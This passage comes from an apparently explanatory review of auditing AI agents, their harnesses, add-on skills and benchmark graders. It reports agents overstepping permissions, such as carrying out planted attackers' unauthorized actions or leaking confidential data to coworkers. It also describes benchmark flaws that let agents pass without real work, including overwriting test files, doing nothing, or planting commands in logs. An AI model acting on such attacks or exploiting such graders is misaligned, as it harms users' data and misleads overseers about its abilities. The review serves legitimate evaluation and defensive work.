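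Recent models can fail in this way when someone attacks them. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models finance, consulting and legal tasks in simulated workspaces that contained planted attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, but it carried out the attacker's unauthorized action in 33% of runs. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra failed in 51 of the 60 runs in which the user had asked it to run a script that the attacker controlled. None of the 120 attacks that relied on planting material in the workspace succeeded against it, partly because it never came across some of them.

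The agents also protected secrets better from outsiders than from coworkers. They often refused to email a passphrase to an outside address, but would put it in a shared folder where an unauthorized coworker could read it. Each model faced each attack only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### The harness as a set of rules

To check an agent's steps, an auditor needs written rules about who may do what. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who developed an audit method called HarnessAudit, describe a harness as a system with six parts:

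- agents, such as the contract agent and the mail agent;
- tools that they can call, such as the file search and the mail sender;
- resources that the tools reach, such as files, records and mailboxes;
- permission rules, which set the tools and resources that each agent may use;
- information-flow rules, which limit what agents may tell each other;
- a procedure for handing over work, confirming actions and checking results.

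The contract agent breaks a permission rule by opening the personnel contract and an information-flow rule by passing on the bank details, even though the mail agent was the right recipient for the summary. An auditor who checked only which tools the agents called and whom they wrote to would miss both faults, because the contract agent is allowed to use the file search and write to the mail agent.

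### How HarnessAudit works

HarnessAudit examines an agent's *trajectory*, the full record of its steps in one run. The researchers write each task as one file containing the user's goal, the agents' roles, the tools and the starting data. For each agent, they label every tool required, forbidden or unnecessary. They also add decoys, such as a neighboring customer's record. The agents see the goal, their own role instructions and the tools, but not the rules or the milestones that will decide their score.

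During execution, the agents work without being scored until they finish or run out of time. Software logs every tool call with its arguments and result, and every message with its sender, recipient and content. In most tasks the tools read and change a small database, and the software saves the database's final state.

After the run, a program loads the hidden rules and searches the log for four kinds of violation: a tool the agent shouldn't have used, a suitable tool applied to the wrong record, a message to the wrong agent, and sensitive data sent to an agent that shouldn't have it. The matching follows fixed rules, so anyone with the stored log can repeat it without running the agents again.

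All this evidence comes from channels that the agents can't write to. If the contract agent reports that it opened only one file, the auditor ignores the statement and checks the log. But when the agents run in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source harness OpenClaw, the log comes from session files that the harness writes, and these can omit steps. The saved database is only a partial check on the log, because it shows which records changed but not which ones an agent only read.

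Three layers of checks use the results. *Boundary compliance* covers whether the agents followed the permission and information-flow rules. *Execution fidelity* covers whether they completed the task and used the right tools on the right records. *System stability* covers how the agents handle vague requests, failing tools and hostile instructions in a tool's output.

Liu and colleagues built 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare, law and software engineering. The tasks average 4.6 agents each. They include 11,586 role-tool pairs, and in about half of these the tool is forbidden for that role. Half of the tasks also have five perturbed versions for the stability layer. The researchers tested ten configurations, each a model in a specific harness.

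### How safety multiplies the rest of the score

The boundary layer has three channels: ordinary tools, tools that reach records (called resource access), and information flow. Each low-severity violation, such as using an unnecessary tool, costs 0.15, and each high-severity one, such as using a forbidden tool, costs 0.30:

adherence in a channel = 1 − min(1, 0.15 × low + 0.30 × high)

The average of the three channels is the adherence S. If C is the completion of the task's milestones, V the validity of the agents' actions and P their stability under disturbance, all from 0 to 1, then

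score = S × (0.70 × C + 0.15 × V + 0.15 × P)

Since S multiplies everything else, an agent with an adherence of 0.5 can't score above 0.5, however well it does the task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw had S = 0.77, C = 0.56, V = 0.56 and P = 0.42. The formula gives 0.77 × 0.539 = 0.415, and Liu and colleagues list 0.41 in their table. Their text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but that is the second-highest score in the table. The text also names Gemini as the overall leader, so 0.41 is almost certainly correct.

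The multiplier penalizes a single high-severity violation only lightly. One such violation lowers its channel to 0.70 and S to 0.90, so an otherwise perfect run that sends a patient's details to the wrong agent scores 0.90. An auditor with a mandatory check for such disclosures would fail the run. However, repeated violations can reduce a channel to zero. This takes seven uses of an unnecessary tool or four uses of a forbidden one, and any more violations in that channel do not lower the score further.

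### Completion against adherence

| Configuration | Completion | Tools | Resource access | Information flow | Adherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
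| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work of all ten configurations but followed the rules much less closely than Gemini, which completed far less. Across the configurations, higher completion tended to go with lower adherence. This is partly because the penalty depends on the number of violations, not on the share of actions that break a rule, so an agent that takes more actions has more chances to lose points. GPT-5.4 took substantially more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw, and its completion rose while its adherence fell. But Opus did better on both measures in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, so higher completion doesn't always come with lower adherence.

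Resource access was the weakest channel in all ten configurations. According to the paper's appendix, this channel counts calls to record-reaching tools that the agent's role shouldn't use at all. It therefore doesn't measure the fault that Liu and colleagues give as the explanation, which is that agents tend to choose a reasonable tool and then apply it to the wrong record. Agents may well do this, but the fault affects only V, where it has a weight of 20%, and V has a weight of 15%. The contract agent that opened a personnel file with its ordinary file search would lose at most 0.03 of its score. The log contains the file's name, so an auditor can write a separate check for this fault.

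Teams of agents broke more rules than single agents. Adherence to rules on tools was 0.91 for single agents and 0.64 for teams, and adherence to rules on resource access was 0.85 and 0.63. On messages between agents, which only teams send, they scored 0.84 for writing to the right recipient but 0.58 for limiting what they shared.

The method adds up the violations of all the agents, so these figures don't show that an agent behaves worse in a team. If each of 4.6 agents broke tool rules as often as the single agent did, the penalty would rise from 0.09 to about 0.41, which is higher than the 0.36 measured for teams. The total is what matters to the company, because each additional agent is another place where a contract can leak.

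Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to real deployments. Nothing stopped the agents from calling tools that the hidden rules forbade, so the results show what agents attempt when they must infer their limits. A company whose servers refuse forbidden calls would see fewer completed violations. The services were simulated in all but the ten software-engineering tasks, and each configuration ran each task once. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, also judged V, P and part of C, although fixed rules decided the adherence figures and 1,364 of the 1,647 milestones.

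The ranking also depends on the choice of weights. A simple average of completion and adherence would leave Gemini first but move Opus in Claude Code from a tie for sixth to second. The models are now several generations old, so the method and the kinds of fault will probably remain useful longer than the ranking.

### Scanning code and settings before a run

An auditor can look for some of these weaknesses without running the agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source program that reads an agent's Python code and settings. In each function, it traces values that come from a user or a model and flags any that reach a dangerous operation. A typical example is a calculator tool that runs whatever text the model gives it as Python code, which is dangerous because a hostile document could lead the model to supply a command instead of a sum. The program also looks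 for passwords and keys in files, and for tool servers with too much access, such as one that can read a whole disk when the agent needs a single folder.

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples of their own with 42 known flaws. It found 40 of the flaws and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively, with no false alarms. Agent Audit read 22,009 lines in less than a second, so a company could run it after every change. It doesn't follow data from one function into another, and its checks of languages other than Python are much cruder.

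Agent Audit did worse in an outside comparison. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran it on two popular open-source projects and checked its findings by hand. None of its findings on Langflow were real flaws, and three on Aider were. Their own system, which also tests each suspected flaw by running the agent, found 11 confirmed flaws in Langflow and 8 in Aider. Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which it reported as exposed credentials. Scanning code also can't establish whether the agent will ever reach the suspicious line, or whether another safeguard would stop it. Lv and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own product, but the gap between these results and the earlier 40 out of 42 is a good reason to distrust detection rates on samples that a tool's makers assembled.

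### Scanning add-ons

Many agents now load *skills*, add-on packages that combine written instructions with scripts and settings. A malicious skill can include instructions for the agent to install a harmful program, presented as a prerequisite. Several companies sell or give away scanners for skills, and researchers have tested these scanners on large collections of skills.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that it treated as harmless. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on skills from held-out sources. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested its own system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

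| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
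| SkillSpector, fixed rules only | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |
| Static scan, trial run and language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 8.3% |

Scanners that use a language model to judge a skill's purpose catch more attacks than scanners with fixed rules, but they also flag harmless skills that install helper programs or ask for access tokens. Fixed rules avoid many of those false alarms but miss attacks written as ordinary instructions. Guo and colleagues point out that the same action can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another, depending on what the skill is for.

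False alarms matter a lot when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table, Sentry's scanner would catch 98 of them and flag about 2,320 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. VirusTotal would catch 22 and flag about 10 harmless ones. An auditor approving 20 skills has time to read every Sentry alarm, but a marketplace operator doesn't.

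The choice of test set also changes the results. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that SkillFortify flagged none of 270 harmless skills, but its makers had generated those skills. Wang and colleagues found that it flagged 272 of 455 harmless skills from another source, or 60%. The rate in the table is lower because it also covers 90 harmless skills from the makers' own collection. VirusTotal's detection rate differs by 66 percentage points between the subsets in Guo and colleagues' collection. The rate is far higher for skills that were actually in circulation, most of which used the same trick. AI-Infra-Guard's makers report in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that it catches nearly every malicious skill in their own benchmark when it uses the strongest models, though false alarms vary by model. Guo and colleagues ran it with a small model.

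Running several scanners doesn't establish whether a skill is safe, because they rarely flag the same skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 19% of the skills, but only 33 skills were flagged by all five.

Running a skill helps more. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in a sandbox that blocked harmful actions and recorded what the skill tried to do. A language model that judged only the skills' contents had an F1 score of 0.70. Adding the sandbox evidence raised the score to 0.85, and adding the findings of a static scan raised it to 0.89. The complete system flagged 5 of the 60 harmless skills, while Cisco's scanner with a language model flagged 40 of them and caught the same number of malicious skills. The two systems used different models and designs, so the trial run doesn't explain the whole difference.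 A malicious skill that waits for a particular date or request could also run harmlessly in the sandbox.

### What each kind of inspection can see

| Fault | Inspection before a run | Inspection of a finished run |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that reaches too much | Visible, even if no agent ever uses it | Visible only if an agent uses the extra access |
| Password left in a settings file | Visible | Usually invisible |
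| Malicious instructions in a skill | Sometimes visible, often with many false alarms | Visible only if something triggers them |
| Suitable tool used on the wrong record | Invisible, though a missing limit is visible | Visible if the log keeps the arguments |
| Confidential text sent to another agent | Invisible | Visible if the log keeps the messages |
| User's instruction lost during a long session | Invisible | Visible only if the harness records the loss |

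The missing limit in the fourth row seems to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an examination of three agent frameworks, all of which control which tools an agent can call but by default don't check the arguments of each call. An auditor can test this in advance by using the file search to request a document in the personnel folder.

Inspecting finished runs also produces errors, partly because logs are incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that applied general safety rules to stored agent runs. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the logs had no timestamps and rarely recorded approvals. Another study they cite included cases where agents had failed to carry out duties. In that study, ready-made monitoring models found at most 49% of the unsafe runs.

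### Building a harness that leaves usable records

Ordinary logs contain prompts and tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen elsewhere, when the harness moves information between the model's prompt, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such *state transfers* and propose that the harness write a short record at each one.

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
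|---|---|---|
| Observation: reading a page, file or tool result | The text contains hostile instructions | Source, trust label, hash of the content |
| Context assembly: building the prompt | A written rule has no control that enforces it | Hashes of rules, tool descriptions and memories; the control behind each rule |
| Compaction: shortening the history | A user's restriction disappears | Restrictions and identifiers kept or dropped; link to the full text |
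| Memory write | The agent stores false or hostile content | Source, writer, result of any check |
| Consolidation: merging memories | A claim survives without the limits on its use | Sources, level of authority, replaced entries |
| Action | The agent does something unauthorized | Tool, arguments, time, approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback: undoing steps | Part of the old state remains | Identifiers of the restored files, history, memory and server cache |
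| Delegation: giving work to another agent | The other agent gets too much data or access | Task, data and permissions passed on; results returned |

Suppose an employee tells the office assistant to send nothing to the law firm before Friday. Later that day, the harness compacts the long session, replacing the early messages with a summary that leaves out the restriction. The assistant then emails the firm. The tool log shows a permitted recipient and a valid credential, so nothing looks wrong. If the harness lists the user's restrictions before and after each compaction, an auditor can find which compaction dropped this one. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction methods kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average.

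A simple program can check whether names and file numbers survived a compaction. It needs a language model to recognize a reworded restriction, but that costs more, and hostile text might fool the model. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest collecting the restrictions from the user's messages before the agent reads anything untrusted.

The records take little time to write and little storage. Over 20,000 trials, writing a record and running the simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. These times exclude checks by a language model, and the full texts and screenshots that the records point to need their own storage.

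Shah and Kathrotia also compared their records with ordinary logs on 120 sound runs and 120 in which they had planted a fault:

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing format (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
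| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The simple checks missed only restrictions that had disappeared without a name or number also disappearing. When the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

The planted faults were of the kinds the records were designed to capture, so the test shows that the records hold the necessary information, not that they would reveal 98% of the faults in a working company. There were no false alarms in 120 runs, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%. Shah and Kathrotia haven't yet tried the system on live production work. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, which writes every record itself, so the auditor still needs the mail server's own log to support a claim about email.

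A company can add the eight records in stages. Shah and Kathrotia recommend starting with actions and approvals, then labeling the sources of text, then covering compaction and merged memories, and adding rollback last. For the office assistant, the first stage alone would log the name of the personnel contract next to the permission the contract agent used to open it.

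## Inspecting the benchmarks and graders

Test systems are supporting infrastructure too, and an auditor can inspect them like any other component. For the office assistant, the test system consists of the 500 test requests, the copies of the file store and mailbox that the tests use, and the *grader*, which is the program, person or model that decides whether each result is correct. A broken grader makes the score wrong, whereas a broken file search correctly lowers the score, because the assistant does worse on the tests that use it.

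### How grading errors change a score

Suppose the assistant really completes a share *p* of its tasks. The grader wrongly fails a share *a* of the good results and wrongly passes a share *b* of the bad ones. The reported score is then

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If the assistant completes 400 of 500 tasks, a grader that fails 5% of good results and passes 20% of bad ones will wrongly fail 20 and wrongly pass 20. The reported score of 80% is correct, although 40 verdicts are wrong. If a better version completes 450 tasks, the same grader reports 87.5% instead of 90%, so a 10-point improvement looks like 7.5 points.

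Running more tests reduces chance variation, but the grader keeps making the same mistakes at the same rate. Somebody has to look at the individual tasks and verdicts.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a test of an agent must meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded.

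Faults in task validity or outcome validity can cause a benchmark to pass an assistant that can't do the task or fail one that can. The task is invalid if the test folder already contains a finished summary of the contract, because the office assistant can copy it without understanding the contract. It is also invalid if the contract is missing, because even a perfect assistant will fail. Outcome validity is at fault when a grader only searches the email for the supplier's name, because it will pass a wrong summary that includes the name. The same is true of a grader that demands an exact wording, because it will fail a good summary that is worded differently.

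### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from benchmarks that eight large AI developers used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, and focused on 17 that test agents. They combined good practices from these benchmarks with faults that other researchers had reported, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. For example, one item requires testers to clear leftover data before each task. It comes partly from KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which left the reference answers in memory where an agent's program could read them.

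The list has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how developers report their results. Only some of the outcome items apply to any one benchmark, depending on whether its grader compares text, runs code, inspects a database or queries a language model.

The researchers applied the list to ten open-source benchmarks, gave one point for each item met, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some of the faults were large:

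| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files without knowing the archive's password | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input values but not their shapes or memory layouts | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching, and a language-model judge that accepts some wrong answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
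| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a browser) | 13 of 46 tasks relied on web pages that had since changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8, although the reference answer is 63 minutes. The OSWorld figure of 28% is probably an upper limit, since it counts all 13 broken tasks out of 46 and the agent might not have solved every one.

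The checklist's scores don't show how many tasks are bad. Zhu, Jin and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, 50 out of 100 for outcome validity on the website for their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They gave it a point for having verified tests, although the reason listed in their paper is that the tests came from public code and that the benchmark's own paper mentions no verification. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. An auditor who only asks whether somebody verified the tests will miss these faulty tests.

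### An agent that does nothing

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Zhu describes one request from the airline test in the slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A customer asks the agent to cancel a ticket and refund it. A capable agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, leaving the database unchanged. The grader passes the agent because the final database matches the expected one.

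An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. Requests of this kind make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline test every time. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The slides give the same 35% for another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high. A second useless agent, which prints the whole database in every reply, scores 40%, because the grader for some tasks checks only for a short text such as "4".

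This makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. Suppose the airline test has 100 tasks and two agents each pass 50. The first passes all 38 tasks that require no change, plus 12 of the other 62. The second passes 20 of the 38 and 30 of the 62, so it is much better at changing bookings correctly. The grader needs to check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer about the refusal, both of which are in the log of the run. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't fix the problem, because a capable agent passes some of those 38 tasks by handling them correctly.

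The two kinds of validity are hard to separate here. Zhu and colleagues use this fault as their example of poor task validity, but in their detailed assessment tau-bench meets every task-validity item and loses points on outcome validity. Both readings make sense, and both lead to the same repair. The task requires no skill if success means leaving the database unchanged, while the grader accepts a failure if success means recognizing that the ticket is non-refundable.

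Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had published results for a trivial agent, a test that takes minutes. *Veritas* (November 2026), an audit of graders, examined 146 tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and found 24 in which a run that does nothing still passes the database comparison. In another 33, such a run fails but a nearly right one passes.

### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker sends a database a command to pause if some condition is true, and learns from the delay whether it is. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command. But a command can appear in the log without the database carrying it out, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. The researchers estimate that this flaw raised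 scores by 32.5 percentage points.

In another attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this test in every trial run, which made the researchers suspicious. They found that the agent could contact the server directly because both were on the same network. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%.

The paper's headline result is that the checklist reduced overestimation by 33%, which means 33 percentage points, not a third. Zhu and colleagues say that cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction, but in describing the repair they don't explain who the experts were or what they checked. Their explanation of the fault is better evidence than the endorsement, since a command in a log plainly doesn't prove that an attack worked. Zhu was also the first author of CVE-Bench, so this was partly a case of developers repairing their own work. Nobody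 compared them with a team that looked for faults without the checklist.

Sometimes developers can only estimate the effect of bad tasks. BIRD tests whether systems can turn questions into database queries, and a review of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. When Zhu and colleagues corrected the leaderboard for these errors, the top system's score fell from 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. Their formula assumes that a system matches a wrong reference as often as a right one. If systems never match the wrong ones, the top system's success rate on tasks with correct references is 74.9 / 88.35, or about 85%. The same errors could therefore make the published score too high or too low, and only inspecting the failed tasks would show which.

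### BenchGuard

Language models can now carry out that kind of inspection cheaply. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, present BenchGuard, which they released in April 2026. For each task, it gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the settings of the test environment. In one request, the model has to:

1. work out what the instruction asks for;
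2. trace the reference program and compare it with the instruction;
3. check whether the grading script measures what the instruction asks for;
4. look for missing or contradictory information;
5. look for wrong file paths and missing software;
6. merge any findings that a single repair would fix, and cite the lines that support each one.

In a typical fault from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the instruction told agents to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script searched for drug names. An agent that followed the instruction would fail. In another task, the instruction named one data file and the reference solution used a different one. The instruction, grading script and reference solution each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to compare them.

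BenchGuard helped find 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, although nine subject experts had already helped review the tasks. Their confirmation is strong evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't show how many others BenchGuard missed, because all 12 came from the audit itself.

A second test gives better evidence of what BenchGuard misses. Experts had separately revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%). The best single model found 13 (54.2%), and at least three of the five agreed on only 11 (45.8%). The count of 20 also depends on which language model judged whether a finding matched an expert's issue. Two other models counted 19 and 17. Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, also employs some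 of BenchGuard's authors, though they report that the experts worked independently of the tool.

All five audits of the 50 tasks cost $14.38 in total and took less than 12 minutes. Reading the results is more work, because the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, or almost eight per task.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

A month later, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and finds each task's instruction, reference answer and grading code. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, then checks those files for faults. This agent can work from the task files alone or also read records of earlier runs, including the test results.

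The auditor has to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced people in the field. A fault is *major* if they could hardly work out what a passing answer requires, or if the tests check for something else. It is *minor* if a competent person could reach the expected answer with some extra work. The auditor does not flag a task that is clear but difficult.

The audit found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. For example, the answer key for MMMU-Pro, a test with images, stated that a fresco by Fra Angelico was made for a royal palace. He had painted it for a convent, so a model that recognized the painting would lose the point.

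These percentages describe the tasks that the system audited. Wang and colleagues took at most a few hundred tasks from most of the large benchmarks, so the figures don't give the share of bad tasks in all 168 benchmarks combined.

To check precision, people reviewed a sample of the findings:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from task files alone | 56 | 73% | 91% |
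| Minor, from task files alone | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, SWE-bench Verified, with records of runs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The 73% comes from 56 findings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. The reviewed findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and precision could be different on the other 156 benchmarks. If the 73% rate held for every benchmark, and each flagged task had only one finding, about 19% of all audited tasks would have a confirmed major fault.

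Some outside confirmation also came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, who had proposed repairs without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues identified 21 faults that those repairs addressed. Auto Benchmark Audit had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

An audit costs about $0.60 per task, so checking the office assistant's 500 test requests would cost roughly $300.

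### What happens to the scores

When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures appear to come from removing tasks with major or minor faults. The rise is much smaller when only major faults count, as the leading system on each benchmark shows:

| Leading system | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
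|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2: Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Some rankings on SWE-bench Verified also changed when the researchers removed both kinds of task. One system rose eight places and another fell eight, though the top three stayed the same. Many of these systems were within two or three points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them.

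This and the checklist's results are the most direct evidence that inspecting a test item by item can change an aggregate metric. Here, inspection revealed that a published number was wrong and by how much, whereas in the Anthropic cases it helped explain a problem users had already noticed.

Whether an audit raises or lowers scores depends partly on which errors the auditors look for. Zhu and colleagues mostly found graders that accepted bad work, so their corrections lowered scores. Auto Benchmark Audit mainly looks for tasks that competent people would fail through no fault of their own, which finds graders that reject good work. Its rules also cover tests that accept trivially wrong answers, but its corrections raised average scores on all five benchmarks with usable data. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit agent that can write new tests to show that code from a passing run is wrong.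 *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports checks for both kinds of error while the benchmark was being built. It describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the points along the way would accept a driving route. An auditor who looks for only one kind of error will move the score in one direction and may make it less accurate.

### Broken tasks or hard ones

Removing tasks raises a system's score whenever the system did worse on them than on the rest, so a filter that removed only sound but difficult tasks would also raise scores. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified solved 396 of the 500 tasks. For its score to reach 90.8%, the filter must have removed at least 64 of the 104 tasks it failed. The score would have risen by the same amount whether those tasks were broken or hard.

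The leaderboard figures come from audits in which the auditor had records of runs and could see which tasks agents had failed. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was simply flagging those failures. On most of the benchmarks they compared, it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more than the version without the records did. The flags therefore don't merely copy the results, but failures may still have influenced some of them. Some connection between flags and failures is inevitable because broken tasks also cause failures.

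Minor faults are a weaker reason to remove a task, because a competent person can by definition overcome them with some work, and working out what a vague request means is part of a programmer's job. Removing such tasks could make the test easier without making it more accurate. The rise of about five points from major faults alone is better supported, because human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of the 25 major findings they checked on that benchmark.

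Repairing a task avoids much of this problem, because the task stays in the test. The ScienceAgentBench team repaired faults that BenchGuard had flagged and retested several models. Tu and colleagues list five results, of which four rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9. These changes are much smaller than those from deleting tasks, though the benchmark was different and the models were weaker.

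A recent revision of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, also repaired more tasks than it removed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that audit agents and human review led to changes in 480 of 731 tasks. The new version has 642 tasks, so the team removed 89 and repaired 391. Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged only 227 of the same 731 tasks, using the task files alone. Either it missed many faults or the later team was stricter. OpenAI had reported that models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As the pass rate nears 100%, bad tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

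### False alarms

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 BIXBench findings that matched none of the experts' issues. Most were general complaints about grading, disputes over reasonable scientific choices or requests for information that agents already had. Only 24 pointed to a strong inconsistency, and these described five separate problems. Sorting them all took less than an hour, which is reasonable for 50 tasks. A company that instead deleted every flagged task automatically would lose many good ones.

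Human reviewers also reject some findings that sound convincing. In one task, agents had to find official web pages for a list of AI models. Auto Benchmark Audit reported a major fault because the reference answer for one model pointed to an individual user's copy of its code. The reviewer rejected this finding, and Wang and colleagues published the case as an example.

Newer systems run the grader before they report a fault. The auditor in *Veritas* reads the grader's code and writes answers that it expects the grader to judge wrongly. The system runs the grader on them, and a second model tries to refute the finding. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, a reference solution with one piece missing got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. In MCP-Atlas, where a language model grades the answers, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the grader was run again on identical input. *Phantom Success,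 Silent Failure* (2026) takes a similar approach to simulated robots. Its agent writes a small test for each suspected fault. Because the agent might write a bad test, the system reruns every test that appears to succeed, adding images of the scene.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 failed runs into agent failures, grading errors, broken tasks and cases with insufficient evidence. The last category is for failures that can't be explained from the records, so that an auditor doesn't blame the test whenever the cause is unclear.

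### Auditors with the same blind spots

If the auditor is a language model, it may misread a task the same way the tested models do. It could also have learned the same wrong fact as the person who wrote the answer key, or a model may have helped write the task.

BenchGuard's results offer some evidence that models tend to miss the same issues. The five models found 45.8%, 37.5%, 50%, 54.2% and 33.3% of the experts' 24 issues. If their misses were independent, all five would miss an issue only about 5% of the time, so together they should have found almost 23, but they found 20. The gap is small, and some issues may be harder than others, but adding a model seems to help less than its individual score suggests. The models still had different strengths. Only GPT-5.4 reported graders that were too closely tied to one way of solving a problem, and only Claude Opus 4.6 exactly identified a case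 of contaminated test data in ScienceAgentBench.

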